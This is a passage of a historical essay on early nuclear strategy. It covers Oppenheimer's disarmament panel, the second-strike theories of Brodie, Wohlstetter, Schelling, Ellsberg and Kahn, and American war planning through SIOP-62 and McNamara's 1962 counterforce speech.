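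Few people in the government supported the panel. At a National Security Council meeting in October, Acheson and Robert Lovett, the secretary of defense, quickly dismissed its proposal, and Truman never saw it. On 1 November 1952 the United States tested the device, code-named Mike, at Enewetak Atoll in the Pacific. It destroyed the entire island it stood on and yielded about 10 megatons, nearly 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. By the two-thirds rule, it could destroy about 80 times the area.

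In January 1953 the panel gave Acheson its final report. The blogger johnw, in *An Account of the Report of the State Department's Disarmament Panel*, quotes its forecast that a thousand Soviet bombs "might be only a few years away", with five thousand soon after. The panel expected each side to have enough weapons to do the other terrible damage, regardless of who had more. This might produce what it called a "strange stability", because everyone would understand that attacking was suicidal. But leaders would have to decide against attacking every time the question arose, so the panel did not expect that understanding to keep the peace indefinitely. If the chance of a wrong decision were only 1 percent a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 40 percent.

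### Why the twenty-thousandth bomb would not help

The panel's report was secret, so its chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, made the argument in public without the numbers. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (1953), he described the government's rule for atomic weapons as simply to keep ahead of the enemy. He guessed that the Soviet Union was about four years behind, with a programme perhaps half the size the American one had been four years earlier. He thought that within ten years this lead would be small comfort, and that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not "in any deep strategic sense" offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth.

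To see why, suppose a country's people and industry are worth 100 units. Its ten largest cities contain 30 of them, the next 40 cities another 30, and the next 150 another 20. The remaining 20 are scattered among small towns and farms. Each bomb that arrives ruins one place, and the attacker targets the most valuable places first.

| Bombs that arrive | Units destroyed | Average gain per additional bomb |
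|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 3 |
| 50 | 60 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.13 |
| 2,000 | 95 | 0.008 |
| 20,000 | 100 | 0.0003 |

If both countries look like this, the one with 20,000 bombs can inflict 100 units of damage and the one with 2,000 can inflict 95. The larger arsenal's additional 18,000 bombs add five units to the damage its owner can inflict, but do not reduce the damage its owner would suffer. American officials later used the same flattening curve to decide how large a force to buy.

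The argument has a gap, however, because the owner of 20,000 bombs could aim some of them at the enemy's airfields. If a surprise attack left the Soviet Union with only ten bombs that could reach America, the damage from Soviet retaliation would fall from 95 units to 30. More weapons can therefore matter a great deal if they destroy other weapons. Oppenheimer gave little attention to this use of them, though he did expect the means of delivery and defence to become more important than the number of bombs.

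Oppenheimer's best-known comparison also leaves open the possibility that an attacker could survive. He likened the two powers to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other but only by risking its own life. Goldfischer takes the essay to be about a Soviet Union that could destroy the United States even if the Americans struck first, which would rule out that possibility, but the comparison itself implies only that the attacker might die. That risk may still be enough to prevent an attack. If killing the rival has a value of 10 and being stung in return has a value of −100, attacking first is worthwhile only when the chance of retaliation is below 10 percent.

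### Candour and continental defence

Oppenheimer did not think the two powers could be left to work this out for themselves. He first proposed that the government publish roughly how many atomic weapons it had, what they would do and where the Soviet Union stood. He assumed that Soviet intelligence already had most of this information, and thought it dangerous if it did not. Secrecy mainly kept Americans ignorant, including those in high positions. A former president, evidently Truman, had seen the evidence and still publicly doubted that the Soviet Union had the bomb at all. Oppenheimer had once preferred to persuade officials in private while his brother Frank lectured to the public. By 1953 Robert was arguing that officials could not think clearly about facts they could not discuss with anyone.

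Critics worried that candour would cause despair or make people want a preventive war. Oppenheimer replied that a country that had not "looked this tiger in the eye" might back into it. He also wanted the government to inform its allies, because European cities were within easy reach of Soviet bombers and European governments knew little about the weapons meant to defend them. President Eisenhower liked the idea of candour and began a public information campaign, but he treated it as an end in itself and gave up the panel's larger aim of preparing for disarmament.

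The proposal for continental defence is more surprising, because the atomic scientists had insisted that no adequate defence existed. Oppenheimer still thought that no defence would be permanent. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, had estimated that the United States might, with luck, intercept 20 to 30 percent of an attack, but Oppenheimer believed that it could do better. In 1952 he had taken part in a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that, according to Goldfischer, estimated that a full-scale defence could intercept 60 to 80 percent.

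With the same imaginary target list, stopping 80 percent of 2,000 bombs lets 400 through and reduces the damage from 95 units to about 82. Stopping 80 percent of 50 bombs lets ten through and reduces the damage from 60 units to 30. Defence is worth having only if the other side keeps its bomber force small. Goldfischer concludes that Oppenheimer hoped for a tacit understanding in which both powers limited their bombers and concentrated on shooting down the other side's. In the essay, Oppenheimer added that good defences would make a later disarmament treaty safer, because a state could hide a few bombs but not enough to get past the defences.

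The Air Force thought this would mean giving up its main strength. Its chief scientist, David Griggs, cited the idea at the 1954 hearings that ended with the Atomic Energy Commission revoking Oppenheimer's security clearance. The formal charges against Oppenheimer also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

### His support for battlefield weapons

Oppenheimer opposed the Super, but not nuclear weapons in general. The committee that rejected the Super recommended, in the same report, more work on tactical atomic weapons, for use against armies and other forces in the field. In 1951 he helped write Project Vista, a study of the defence of western Europe, which proposed setting aside a third of the American stockpile for tactical weapons. Borghi shows that his support for tactical weapons reversed his earlier view. In 1946 he had told Truman that atomic bombs were effective mainly against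 cities, but by 1948 he was advocating smaller ones. He was appalled by Air Force plans to destroy dozens of Soviet cities at the start of a war, and hoped that with tactical weapons "battle could be brought back to the battlefield".

Goldfischer interprets these positions as a search for the least destructive force that could still deter an attack. On that reading, Oppenheimer wanted enough tactical weapons to stop an invasion, enough defence to protect cities, and no hydrogen bombs. The policy is coherent, but it does not depend on the belief that a nuclear war has no winner. Someone who relies on that belief to prevent war wants the destruction to remain unbearable, whereas Oppenheimer was trying to reduce it. During the Korean War he said that atomic weapons were usable only as part of a campaign "whose purpose is military victory".

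Oppenheimer could consistently hold that an exchange of attacks on cities would ruin both sides while a war fought with small bombs against armies could be won. But the second claim assumes that the war would stay on the battlefield, and many Europeans lived where that battlefield would be. He acknowledged that atomic weapons were a more immediate peril to Europe than to the United States. His argument for stopping at some number of bombs is also weaker in a war against armies, because armies offer far more targets than cities do. He conceded that the twenty-thousandth bomb might be useful in supplying a great war.

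His own government's plans were an even greater obstacle. He wrote in the 1953 essay that the United States had a "rather rigid commitment" to open a war with a massive strategic assault. A Soviet commander who expected such an assault would have had little reason to spare American cities, however carefully NATO used its smaller weapons in Germany.

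## How strategists turned the argument into a theory of deterrence, 1946–1960

Robert Oppenheimer looked for ways to make a nuclear war smaller. Other writers, mostly social scientists, wanted to prevent one by ensuring that whoever started it would suffer for it. One of them, Bernard Brodie, was a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale when the bomb fell on Hiroshima. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, he stopped studying sea power within days and began a book about nuclear strategy.

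### Brodie and the purpose of armed forces

*The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946), a book by five scholars, began with eight premises about the bomb, all Brodie's. Four matched what the atomic scientists were saying: one to ten bombs could destroy any city, no adequate defence existed, the world had plenty of uranium, and other countries would get the bomb too. Homrig (1988), in *Book Analysis*, quotes Brodie's estimate that other countries would take five to ten years to get it.

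The other four premises concerned strategy. Brodie expected bombers to fly much further than before, because a single atomic bomb did enough damage to justify sending a crew on a one-way flight. He thought sabotage was a real but exaggerated danger. He also argued that neither a better air force nor a larger stock of bombs would make a country safe. On 28 August 1944, the best day of London's defence against German flying bombs, the British shot down 97 of the 101 that approached, and four reached the city. If those four had been atomic bombs, the day would have been a catastrophe. Brodie also reasoned that if 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy either country's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000. Oppenheimer later made a similar comparison.

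In the book's next chapter, *Implications for Military Policy*, Brodie (1946) worked out what followed from these premises. Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon for aggressors. Brodie replied that this was true only if the aggressor did not have to fear retaliation. An attacker facing retaliation would lose more than any defeated country in history, so "no victory, even if guaranteed in advance" would be worth it. This makes pV − C negative even when p, the chance of victory, is 1. A good chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an attack, and so would the attacker's belief that there was a good chance.

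Armed forces had always existed chiefly to win wars. Brodie concluded that from then on the chief purpose of the American military establishment "must be to avert them," and he could see almost no other useful purpose for it.

Brodie thought the United States still had to be armed, and that its first task was to guarantee that it could strike back after an attack. For this he wanted a new kind of force, with bombs and aircraft or rockets spread over many large reservations, underground where possible, and with their own communications. Their commander would have authority to retaliate once he was certain that atomic bombs were hitting the country, since his superiors might be dead. This makes retaliation more certain but also lets one officer's mistake start a war, a problem that later strategists took more seriously.

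In the introduction to the same book, Frederick Dunn used the threat of retaliation to answer a difficulty in the plans for international control. The more thoroughly the world got rid of its bombs, the more a state could gain by secretly making a few. Brodie and colleagues proposed to remove that gain. If other states kept bombs and would use them at once, even a violator that won the war would have conquered only ruins. Dunn still wanted inspection and patient diplomacy, but he saw the bomb as the best available means of enforcing an agreement, whereas the atomic scientists saw it as the danger an agreement had to remove.

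Brodie did not expect the threat to work every time. Fear of war had been unusually deep and widespread in the 1930s, and war had come anyway. He thought a future Hitler might exploit other countries' horror of the bomb to take one small territory after another, until a peaceful settlement was no longer possible. If a war began without atomic weapons, each side would have an "intolerable fear" that the other was about to use them, and might therefore use its own first.

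### Borden's war between forces

William Borden, a former bomber pilot, disagreed about what the bombs would hit. In *There Will Be No Time* (1946), he argued that an attacker would first strike the enemy's air bases and launching sites, because cities could not retaliate and could be attacked later. Borden had seen a German V-2 rocket streak past his aircraft as he flew home from a night mission in 1944, and he argued that long-range rockets with atomic warheads would decide the next war before either side could mobilise its factories or reserves.

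An invented example shows the appeal of this plan. Country A has 200 rockets and country B has 100, each on its own launching site. If A fires at B's cities, B can answer with all 100 rockets. If A instead fires 150 rockets at B's launching sites and destroys 95 of B's rockets, B has five left and A has 50. B could still ruin five cities, but only by exposing 50 of its own to retaliation, and its government might well surrender. A could consider itself the winner, particularly if it had expected B to attack.

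Brodie thought such a clean result was unlikely. The Allies had dropped thousands of tons of bombs on the launching sites for German V-weapons, but the firing stopped only when they occupied the sites. Brodie doubted that troops could descend on sites all over a large country quickly enough to prevent retaliation. He also assumed that atomic bombs would remain too scarce to use on anything much smaller than a city. That assumption weakened during the 1950s, as the United States and the Soviet Union built bombs by the thousand and developed hydrogen bombs that could knock out an airfield even with a near miss.

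The disagreement is about whether the victim of a nuclear attack can still retaliate, which is called a second-strike capability. Borden later worked for the congressional committee on atomic energy. In November 1953 he wrote a letter claiming that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and the letter led to the security hearings of 1954.

### Wohlstetter's six hurdles

By the late 1950s most Western commentators took Brodie's condition for granted. They reasoned that because both powers had hydrogen bombs, each could ruin the other, so neither would attack. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute funded by the Air Force, thought this view was dangerously wrong. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he traced it to Oppenheimer's two scorpions and listed Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger and George Kennan among the people who held it.

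Wohlstetter's main point was that owning nuclear weapons does not guarantee a second-strike capability. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that if the Russians had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had ten obsolete bombers with hydrogen bombs, only a madman would attack. Wohlstetter agreed that ten hydrogen bombs on Soviet cities sounded terrible enough, but he pointed out that Rovere had assumed they would arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten different bases, in shelters that would survive unless they were inside a bomb's crater, Wohlstetter put the chance of one bomber surviving such a large attack at about one in a million.

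A force that could strike back had to clear six hurdles:

1. operate year after year in peacetime at a bearable cost, without too many accidents or false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and get the order to the crews;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission;
5. get past the enemy's fighters and anti-aircraft missiles;
6. destroy the target even if the enemy has built shelters, spread out its industry or evacuated its people.

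Losses at each stage of a retaliatory strike compound. Suppose a country can afford to run 400 bombers. If 40 percent survive an attack, 90 percent of those receive the order to retaliate, 80 percent of those have enough fuel, 60 percent of those get through the enemy's defenses and 70 percent of those destroy their targets, about 48 bombers succeed. If a second country also has 400 bombers but only 4 percent survive the attack, about five succeed, assuming the other percentages are the same. Anyone who compared only the sizes of the two arsenals would call the countries equally strong.

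Wohlstetter found that no single improvement solved the problem, since a system that did well at one hurdle tended to do badly at another. Submarines carrying Polaris missiles would be hard to find, but hard to reach with an order if the enemy had destroyed the communication centres. Small missiles were easy to hide but could carry fewer decoys. Spreading bombers over more bases helped for a while, but a $16 million missile could destroy a squadron that cost about half a billion dollars over five years. Air Force testimony showed that American bombers flew 31 hours a month on average, or about 4 percent of the time, and that some of those flights carried no bombs. Many people wrongly believed that a third of the force was always in the air, ready to fight.

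Shelters made the last hurdle much higher. Five half-megaton weapons of average accuracy might kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000. If the inhabitants had strong blast shelters, the attacker would need about 60 to kill as many, and deep rock shelters might raise the number above 1,000.

The French general Pierre Gallois disputed this picture. He calculated that an attacker would need between 5,000 and 25,000 missiles to destroy 400 underground launching sites, and concluded that even a middling power could protect itself. Wohlstetter answered that the result depended on the accuracy of the missiles and the strength of the sites, which Gallois had not specified. He also rejected the argument that uncertainty about success would deter an attacker, because the attacker chooses the moment and knows its own forces. On 3 December 1941, less than a week before Japan attacked,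 the commander of British forces in the Far East had found "a reassuring state of uncertainty in Japan".

Soviet missile forces grew more slowly than Wohlstetter and many others feared. American satellite photographs had shown by late 1961 that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles. The United States did not reach the point where it might lose its power to retaliate, which counts against Wohlstetter's alarm about the early 1960s. His six hurdles still applied, and the United States cleared the second partly by building the submarines and buried missiles he had discussed.

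His readers could draw very different lessons from the paper. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* used it to argue that American strength had to be "overwhelming — not marginal". But if an enemy can destroy nine-tenths of a force on the ground, doubling the force may only give that enemy more reason to strike early. Wohlstetter made this objection to the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was preparing to base in Europe. Crews could not store the fuel in the missiles, which apparently had no blast-resistant shelters and were within easy reach of Soviet forces. They would be hard to use in retaliation but quite effective in a surprise attack.

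### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Wohlstetter compared the worst case, in which each side can destroy the other's forces and cities by striking first, to a gunfight in a Western. Waiting is then extremely risky, even if neither side wants to attack. Schelling described this reciprocal fear of surprise attack in 1958, and an invented example shows how it could lead even rational governments to strike first.

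Suppose peace has a value of 0 to each side, striking first a value of −50 and being struck first a value of −100. Striking first is better than being struck because it destroys some of the weapons the enemy would have used. Let q be the chance that the enemy will attack if one waits. Waiting is then worth −100q on average and striking is worth −50, so a government that accepts these numbers should strike if q is above 50 percent. War is worse than peace for both sides, even the one that strikes first, but each would still attack if it became sure enough that the other was about to.

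Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) called this threshold the "critical risk". If peace counts as zero, the critical risk equals the loss from striking first divided by the loss from being struck first. Suppose both countries move their weapons into submarines and deep silos. An attacker can no longer destroy many of them, so striking first brings a loss of 95, compared with 100 for being struck first. The threshold is then 95/100, so a government should wait unless it is more than 95 percent sure of being attacked.

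Strategists call this crisis stability, the degree to which neither side gains by striking first when war seems likely. Secure weapons improve it without making war less destructive, because they make striking first almost as bad as being struck. In the example, they make war more destructive for whoever starts it.

Governments rarely think that war is more likely than not, but each side's fear of the other's fear can push their estimates above a threshold of 50 percent. Suppose that neither government knows how nervous the other is, and that both start from the same estimates. Each sees a 10 percent chance that the other will attack whatever happens. Each sees a further 15 percent chance that the other would attack if it put its own risk of being attacked at 10 percent, which brings the total to 25 percent. Another 20 percent chance that the other would attack at a risk of 25 percent brings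 the total to 45 percent, and a further 10 percent chance that it would attack at 45 percent brings it to 55 percent. At that point, even a government that would wait at any risk below 50 percent has a reason to strike.

Only the first 10 percent of that total came from a government that wanted to attack. The rest came from governments reacting to what they thought others would do. If secure forces raised all the later thresholds above 10 percent, the total would stay at 10 percent. So a war that neither side can win may still begin, depending partly on how each side has arranged its weapons.

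The same arithmetic shows how a new weapon can make its owner less safe. Ellsberg used Wohlstetter's example of vulnerable missiles in Europe. If the Soviet Union struck first, it could destroy the missiles, so they would barely change what it suffered. But they would make an American first strike a good deal worse for the Soviet Union, say −120 instead of −100. The Soviet threshold for striking first then falls from 50 percent to about 42 percent. Ellsberg added that the missiles would also make an American first strike more attractive to the United States, and if Soviet leaders understood this, they would think such a strike more likely.

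On this view, each country gains when its enemy's weapons are harder to destroy. This was awkward for military planners, who had always wanted enemy weapons to be easy to destroy, but it gave them a reason to negotiate. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, Schelling (2005) argued that a country could take its own defence seriously and still work with an enemy to improve both sides' forces. He and Wohlstetter also looked for a form of disarmament that did not depend on trust. A treaty that left each side a few vulnerable missiles might be worse than no treaty, because a country that hid a handful more could gain a decisive advantage.

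Ellsberg's analysis is crude, as he said himself, because no government can measure its rival's fear to the nearest percentage point, and leaders who believe that war would be a disaster may refuse to start one at any threshold. Brodie had observed that no modern country had suffered a surprise attack during apparently profound peace, so the model matters mainly once a serious quarrel is under way. But in a crisis a government may have only minutes to interpret an ambiguous radar signal, and it helps if mistakenly waiting would not be fatal.

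Bombers that could take off at the first warning were more likely to survive an attack, but they might also start a war because of a false alarm. Under the Air Force's "fail-safe" procedure, bombers flew towards their targets on a serious warning but turned back unless they received a specific order to continue, so they would come home if the radio failed during a false alarm. Wohlstetter thought this far better than having bombers fly on unless someone recalled them, because then a single broken radio could start a war. Schelling likewise wanted forces that would not go off "like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights started flashing.

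### A threat that leaves something to chance

A force that can survive an attack makes the threat of retaliation believable. But the United States was also promising to defend western Europe, and that promise was harder to believe. Suppose losing a small piece of allied territory is worth −10 to the defender and a nuclear war is worth −100. The defender would like to threaten war to prevent an attack, but once the attack has happened, carrying out the threat would turn a loss of 10 into a loss of 100. An aggressor who knows this may seize the territory and expect the defender to do nothing.

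The belief that nobody can win a nuclear war makes this problem worse. If nobody can win, the threatened harm is greater, but the state making the threat has even less reason to carry it out.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) proposed that the defender threaten a risk of war instead of war itself. If a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, the driver can hardly frighten him by threatening to crash the car, but the driver can speed up. At high speed both of them might die even if the driver doesn't want to crash, and the hitchhiker can end the danger by throwing the gun out of the window. This works only because the danger rises gradually with speed. If the car were perfectly safe below 60 miles an hour and certain to leave the road at 60, the hitchhiker would know that the driver would never reach 60.

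A limited war between great powers also becomes dangerous gradually. Troops fire on each other, both sides put their nuclear forces on alert, and someone may misread a signal or exceed an order. Neither government can be sure of preventing this. Schelling therefore compared American troops in Europe to a series of tripwires, rather than a single one that would either set off a general war or fail. Each tripwire was attached to a chance mechanism, and the danger grew as the enemy moved from one to the next.

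In the earlier example, the territory was worth 10 to the defender. If it is worth 4 to the aggressor, and each side would lose 100 in a war, then a 5 percent chance of war means an expected loss of 5 for each. The aggressor would be risking 5 to gain 4, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. The defender would be risking 5 to save 10, so accepting the risk makes sense. The threat of certain war failed because the defender would lose ten times what the territory was worth, but the threat of a 5 percent chance of war is believable because the defender's expected loss is only half the territory's value.

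Schelling saw other advantages in threatening a risk of general war. If the aggressor has misunderstood the threat, or cannot stop its troops in time, the defender still has nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding that war. An aggressor who defies the threat once without starting a war also learns very little about the danger, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

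The main objection is that, as in Russian roulette, a government that relies on such threats has to run the risk again in each new crisis. If the chance of war is 5 percent every time, the chance of at least one war in 14 crises is slightly more than half. The aggressor can also use this method, by making local resistance look likely to escalate. If both sides do so, the one that cares less about a catastrophe, or can appear to, has the advantage.

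Schelling hoped that secure weapons and careful procedures would make accidental war less likely, yet he also suggested that a side losing a limited war might do best to keep the risk of a general war "within moderate limits above zero". These positions are in tension but compatible, since a driver can want good brakes and still use speed to frighten a passenger. But a government cannot set the risk as precisely as a driver sets a speed. Schelling noted that it cannot simply announce that it was 2 percent ready for war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to take a dangerous action, and nobody knows exactly how much risk that action creates.

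Wohlstetter drew a more cautious conclusion from the same fact. He agreed that any limited war between the great powers raised the chance of a general one, and thought the speed and confusion of a limited nuclear war would raise it most. He wanted the West to spend more on conventional weapons so it could resist a small attack without relying on the fear of a larger war.

### Kahn's tragic but distinguishable states

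Wohlstetter had also questioned whether a nuclear war would mean extinction. He wrote that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered well, and that in some circumstances its leaders might expect to lose far fewer if they launched a well-planned nuclear attack. If they also faced a revolt in eastern Europe or feared an American strike, attacking could seem less risky than waiting.

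Herman Kahn turned this observation into a much longer argument. By 1960 he had spent eleven years at RAND studying how weapons and strategy affected each other, and had advised the government on civil defence (Air & Space Forces Magazine). In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he complained that people who said a war would destroy everyone had stopped thinking about how bad different wars would be. He set out a range of possible outcomes for the United States, which then had about 180 million people, in a table of "tragic but distinguishable postwar states":

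| Dead | Years until the economy recovers |
|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn asked whether the survivors of a nuclear war would envy the dead. He answered that, with reasonable preparations, most survivors and their descendants could lead normal and happy lives. He divided the country into the largest cities, which an attack might destroy, and the rest, which he thought could rebuild them. He argued that shelters, stockpiles and a force able to destroy Soviet weapons might greatly reduce deaths and shorten the recovery.

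Kahn wanted to limit American deaths for strategic as well as humane reasons. When he asked Americans how many deaths would be acceptable in defending Europe, their answers fell between 10 and 60 million. An American threat to strike first in answer to an invasion of Europe would be believable if the United States could keep its losses within that range, but it would be a bluff if the country expected to lose 160 million people. Schelling had looked for a way to make a threat believable even though carrying it out would be ruinous, whereas Kahn wanted to reduce the damage the United States would suffer if it carried out the threat.

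Kahn also imagined a Doomsday Machine, a computer wired to enough bombs to kill everyone on Earth if the Soviet Union crossed a stated line. The machine would make war impossible to win and retaliation certain. Almost nobody he asked wanted to build it, because any mistake would be irreversible. Anyone who relies on the horror of war to prevent it has to explain why more horror would not be better, and Kahn thought most people who did so had no answer.

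The best-known reply was a moral objection from James Newman, who reviewed the book in *Scientific American* in 1961 and called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Many readers felt the same way, but the objection did not show that Kahn was wrong to distinguish between 2 million deaths and 160 million. Wohlstetter had made the same distinction in milder language. He wrote that since a war could start by accident, defences might make the difference between 50 million survivors and 120 million, and that it would be quite wrong to dismiss this as unimportant.

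Kahn's estimates of recovery are easier to dispute. No country had ever lost its 50 largest cities in a day, so he had no case to check them against. It is also unclear whether small towns could rebuild the cities, because the towns depend on cities for fuel, spare parts, banking and medicine. Brodie had predicted in 1946 that even places the bombs missed would fall into disorder as the cities around them collapsed. If he was right, the number of years in the second column could be far too low, and the deaths in the first would keep rising after the war ended.

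Even if Kahn's table were correct, it would support limiting the damage from a nuclear war, not the claim that one could be won, because every row is worse than peace. To call any of those outcomes a win, Kahn needed the alternative to war to be terrible too, such as a Soviet conquest of Europe that Americans would sacrifice tens of millions of lives to prevent.

Ellsberg objected to the threat itself, because a force good enough to make an American first strike believable would conflict with the aim of discouraging a Soviet one. Suppose, in the earlier example, that America builds shelters. If it strikes first, only a few Soviet missiles survive to retaliate, so the shelters reduce its loss from 50 to 20. If it is struck first, they reduce its loss only from 100 to 90. Striking first now makes sense for America when the chance of a Soviet attack is above 22 percent, down from 50 percent.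 Soviet leaders can do the same calculation, which gives them more reason to fear an attack and to strike first themselves. The shelters would save lives in a war but make that war more likely, and nobody could say confidently which effect was larger.

Kahn's partial answer, which Ellsberg cited, was that the United States could threaten to destroy Soviet cities if the Soviet Union struck first, and prepare to spare them if war began in any other way. If the Soviet Union would then lose 95 by striking first and 60 by being struck first, it would do better to wait even if it was certain of an American attack. But this would work only if Soviet leaders believed that American bombers would spare Moscow, and in December 1960 American officers completed a war plan that targeted cities and military bases together.

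## American war plans and assured destruction, 1953–1968

Dwight Eisenhower approved that war plan in the last weeks of his presidency, although it frightened him too. He had received years of secret briefings on how many Americans a nuclear war would kill. The next two administrations kept much of the plan's structure, but their officials came to accept in private that neither side could fight a nuclear war without terrible losses.

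### What Eisenhower heard

Eisenhower inherited about 720 atomic bombs from Truman, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Posture During the Cold War* (2020). In January 1954 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, announced that the United States would depend mainly on a great capacity to retaliate "by means and at places of our choosing". Commentators called this policy massive retaliation. It cost less than matching the Soviet and Chinese armies, but it put American cities at risk over distant disputes, because the Soviet Union was building bombs too.

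Each year, a small, secret staff called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee worked through an imaginary war and briefed the president and the National Security Council on the estimated losses. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) reproduces summaries of the subcommittee's reports, with some passages still censored.

| Report | Imagined war | American dead | Dead on the other side |
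|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Soviet surprise attack in 1961 | 50 million | 196 million in the Soviet Union, China and their allies |
| 1959 | Soviet attack in 1962, with American forces already on alert | 60 million | 96 million in the Soviet Union |
| 1961 | Soviet surprise attack in 1963 | 48–71 million | 67 million in the Soviet Union, 76 million in China |

In the 1958 version, 553 Soviet weapons burned out 169,000 square miles of the United States, and lethal radiation covered up to half the country. American forces hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people, including Moscow with 100 megatons. Although the United States lost more than a quarter of its people, the subcommittee concluded that the "balance of strength" would afterwards favour it over the Soviet Union.

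Eisenhower thought the attack would paralyse the Soviet Union and saw no need for its "100 per cent pulverization". He said there was "a human limit" to the devastation people could endure. He still planned for nuclear war, and asked which targets would best deter the Soviet Union. The subcommittee's staff compared attacks on military targets, attacks on cities and industry, and an "optimum mix" of both.

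The staff recommended the mix in October 1959 because it would let the United States "prevail". Official policy defined this as surviving as a nation while the enemy lost the will and ability to fight, so a country could prevail and still be far worse off than at peace. The staff doubted that the United States could achieve even this modest goal once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles. They therefore proposed to destroy those missiles before launch, which gave them a reason to want more counterforce weapons.

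### The first integrated plan

The optimum mix became the basis of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. SIOP-62, for fiscal year 1962, took effect on 1 April 1961. Before then each senior commander had planned his own nuclear strikes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP-62 Brief* (1961) explained that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's long-range bombers and missiles, had planned only about half of the scheduled strikes, and that several commanders often wanted to hit the same target.

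*The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) gives the plan's totals from an April 1961 cable. The full force would deliver 3,240 weapons to 1,060 aim points in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries, about 151 of them urban-industrial. The part on constant alert would deliver 1,706 weapons to 725 aim points, 130 of them urban-industrial.

The historian Fred Kaplan, who took notes from Navy files before the Navy closed them again, reported that the alert force would kill 175 million Soviet and Chinese people and the full force 285 million. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) later published lower estimates by the Joint Chiefs of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish deaths.

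The largest estimated death toll comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who was advising the Pentagon in 1961. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) he recalled seeing a graph that projected 275 million immediate Soviet and Chinese deaths, rising to 325 million within six months. He put the worldwide total at about 600 million, including deaths from fallout in allied and neutral countries. The 275 million is close to Kaplan's figure for the full force, but the 600 million rests on Ellsberg's account.

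All the official estimates were probably too low. Planners counted damage from blast but not from fire. The National Security Archive's *Long-Classified U.S. Estimates of Nuclear War Casualties During the Cold War* (2022) finds that official studies regularly underestimated deaths for decades.

Because planners left out fire damage, they also assigned more weapons to each target, and high standards of certainty raised the number further. They estimated that each bomber or missile in the alert force had about a 75 percent chance of reaching its target, so two weapons give 94 percent assurance of a hit and three give 98 percent. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that the plan demanded 97 percent assurance for 202 aim points. Meeting that standard takes three weapons per aim point, and usually at least two of them would arrive.

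Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, said that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force needed, and raising it to 99 percent would double it. Each additional weapon removes only a fraction of the remaining chance of failure, so cutting that chance from 10 percent to 1 percent takes as many weapons as cutting it from 100 percent to 10 percent.

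General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought prevailing mattered so much that planners should err on the side of too much force. His argument makes some sense for a first strike. If the Soviet Union had 200 loaded missile sites, destroying 90 percent of them would leave 20 and destroying 97 percent would leave six, a difference that could spare 14 American cities. The argument makes much less sense for retaliation, when many of the sites would be empty, but SIOP-62 used the same target list for both. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, questioned why a retaliatory strike should send five weapons at a base that might have nothing left on it.

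A president could carry out the plan on warning of a Soviet attack or after one had begun, but had little choice about what to hit. The Marine Corps commandant, David Shoup, asked whether he could leave out China if it was not fighting. General Thomas Power, who directed the planning, reportedly said he hoped nobody would want to, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup replied that a plan killing millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war" was not the American way. The plan included some wording about withholding strikes, but Shoup thought it too weak to rely on.

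Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, compared the required damage with Hiroshima and was struck by "the extremes to which we have gone". He warned that fallout from so many weapons would endanger Americans and their allies. The admirals had a stake in the argument, because the Air Force was gaining control of nuclear planning at the Navy's expense. But Kistiakowsky, who had no such stake, reached much the same conclusions.

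Eisenhower told his naval aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", and he wanted to cut it back to what deterrence required. But he had insisted on a single, fully integrated opening strike, and he had run out of time to change the resulting plan. Kistiakowsky himself had recommended putting it into effect as the best available.

### McNamara's counterforce speech

Robert McNamara heard a briefing on SIOP-62 two weeks after becoming secretary of defense. He asked how many weapons the planners would assign to a city like Nagasaki, which a single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed, and learned that they would assign three of 80 kilotons each. He thought the plan's fallout could be "fantastic".

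That October, McNamara proposed forces somewhere between "minimum deterrence" and a "full first strike capability", according to *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21*. He rejected the minimum because deterrence might fail, and the United States would then want to be able to attack the enemy's remaining military forces.

McNamara made the idea public at the University of Michigan in June 1962. He said the United States should aim to destroy an enemy's military forces rather than its population, and keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy cities later. This would give the enemy "the strongest imaginable incentive to refrain from striking our own cities". He wanted to limit damage through bargaining as well as by destroying weapons. If the two countries' cities held 150 million people and both governments spared them, most of those people would survive even a terrible war.

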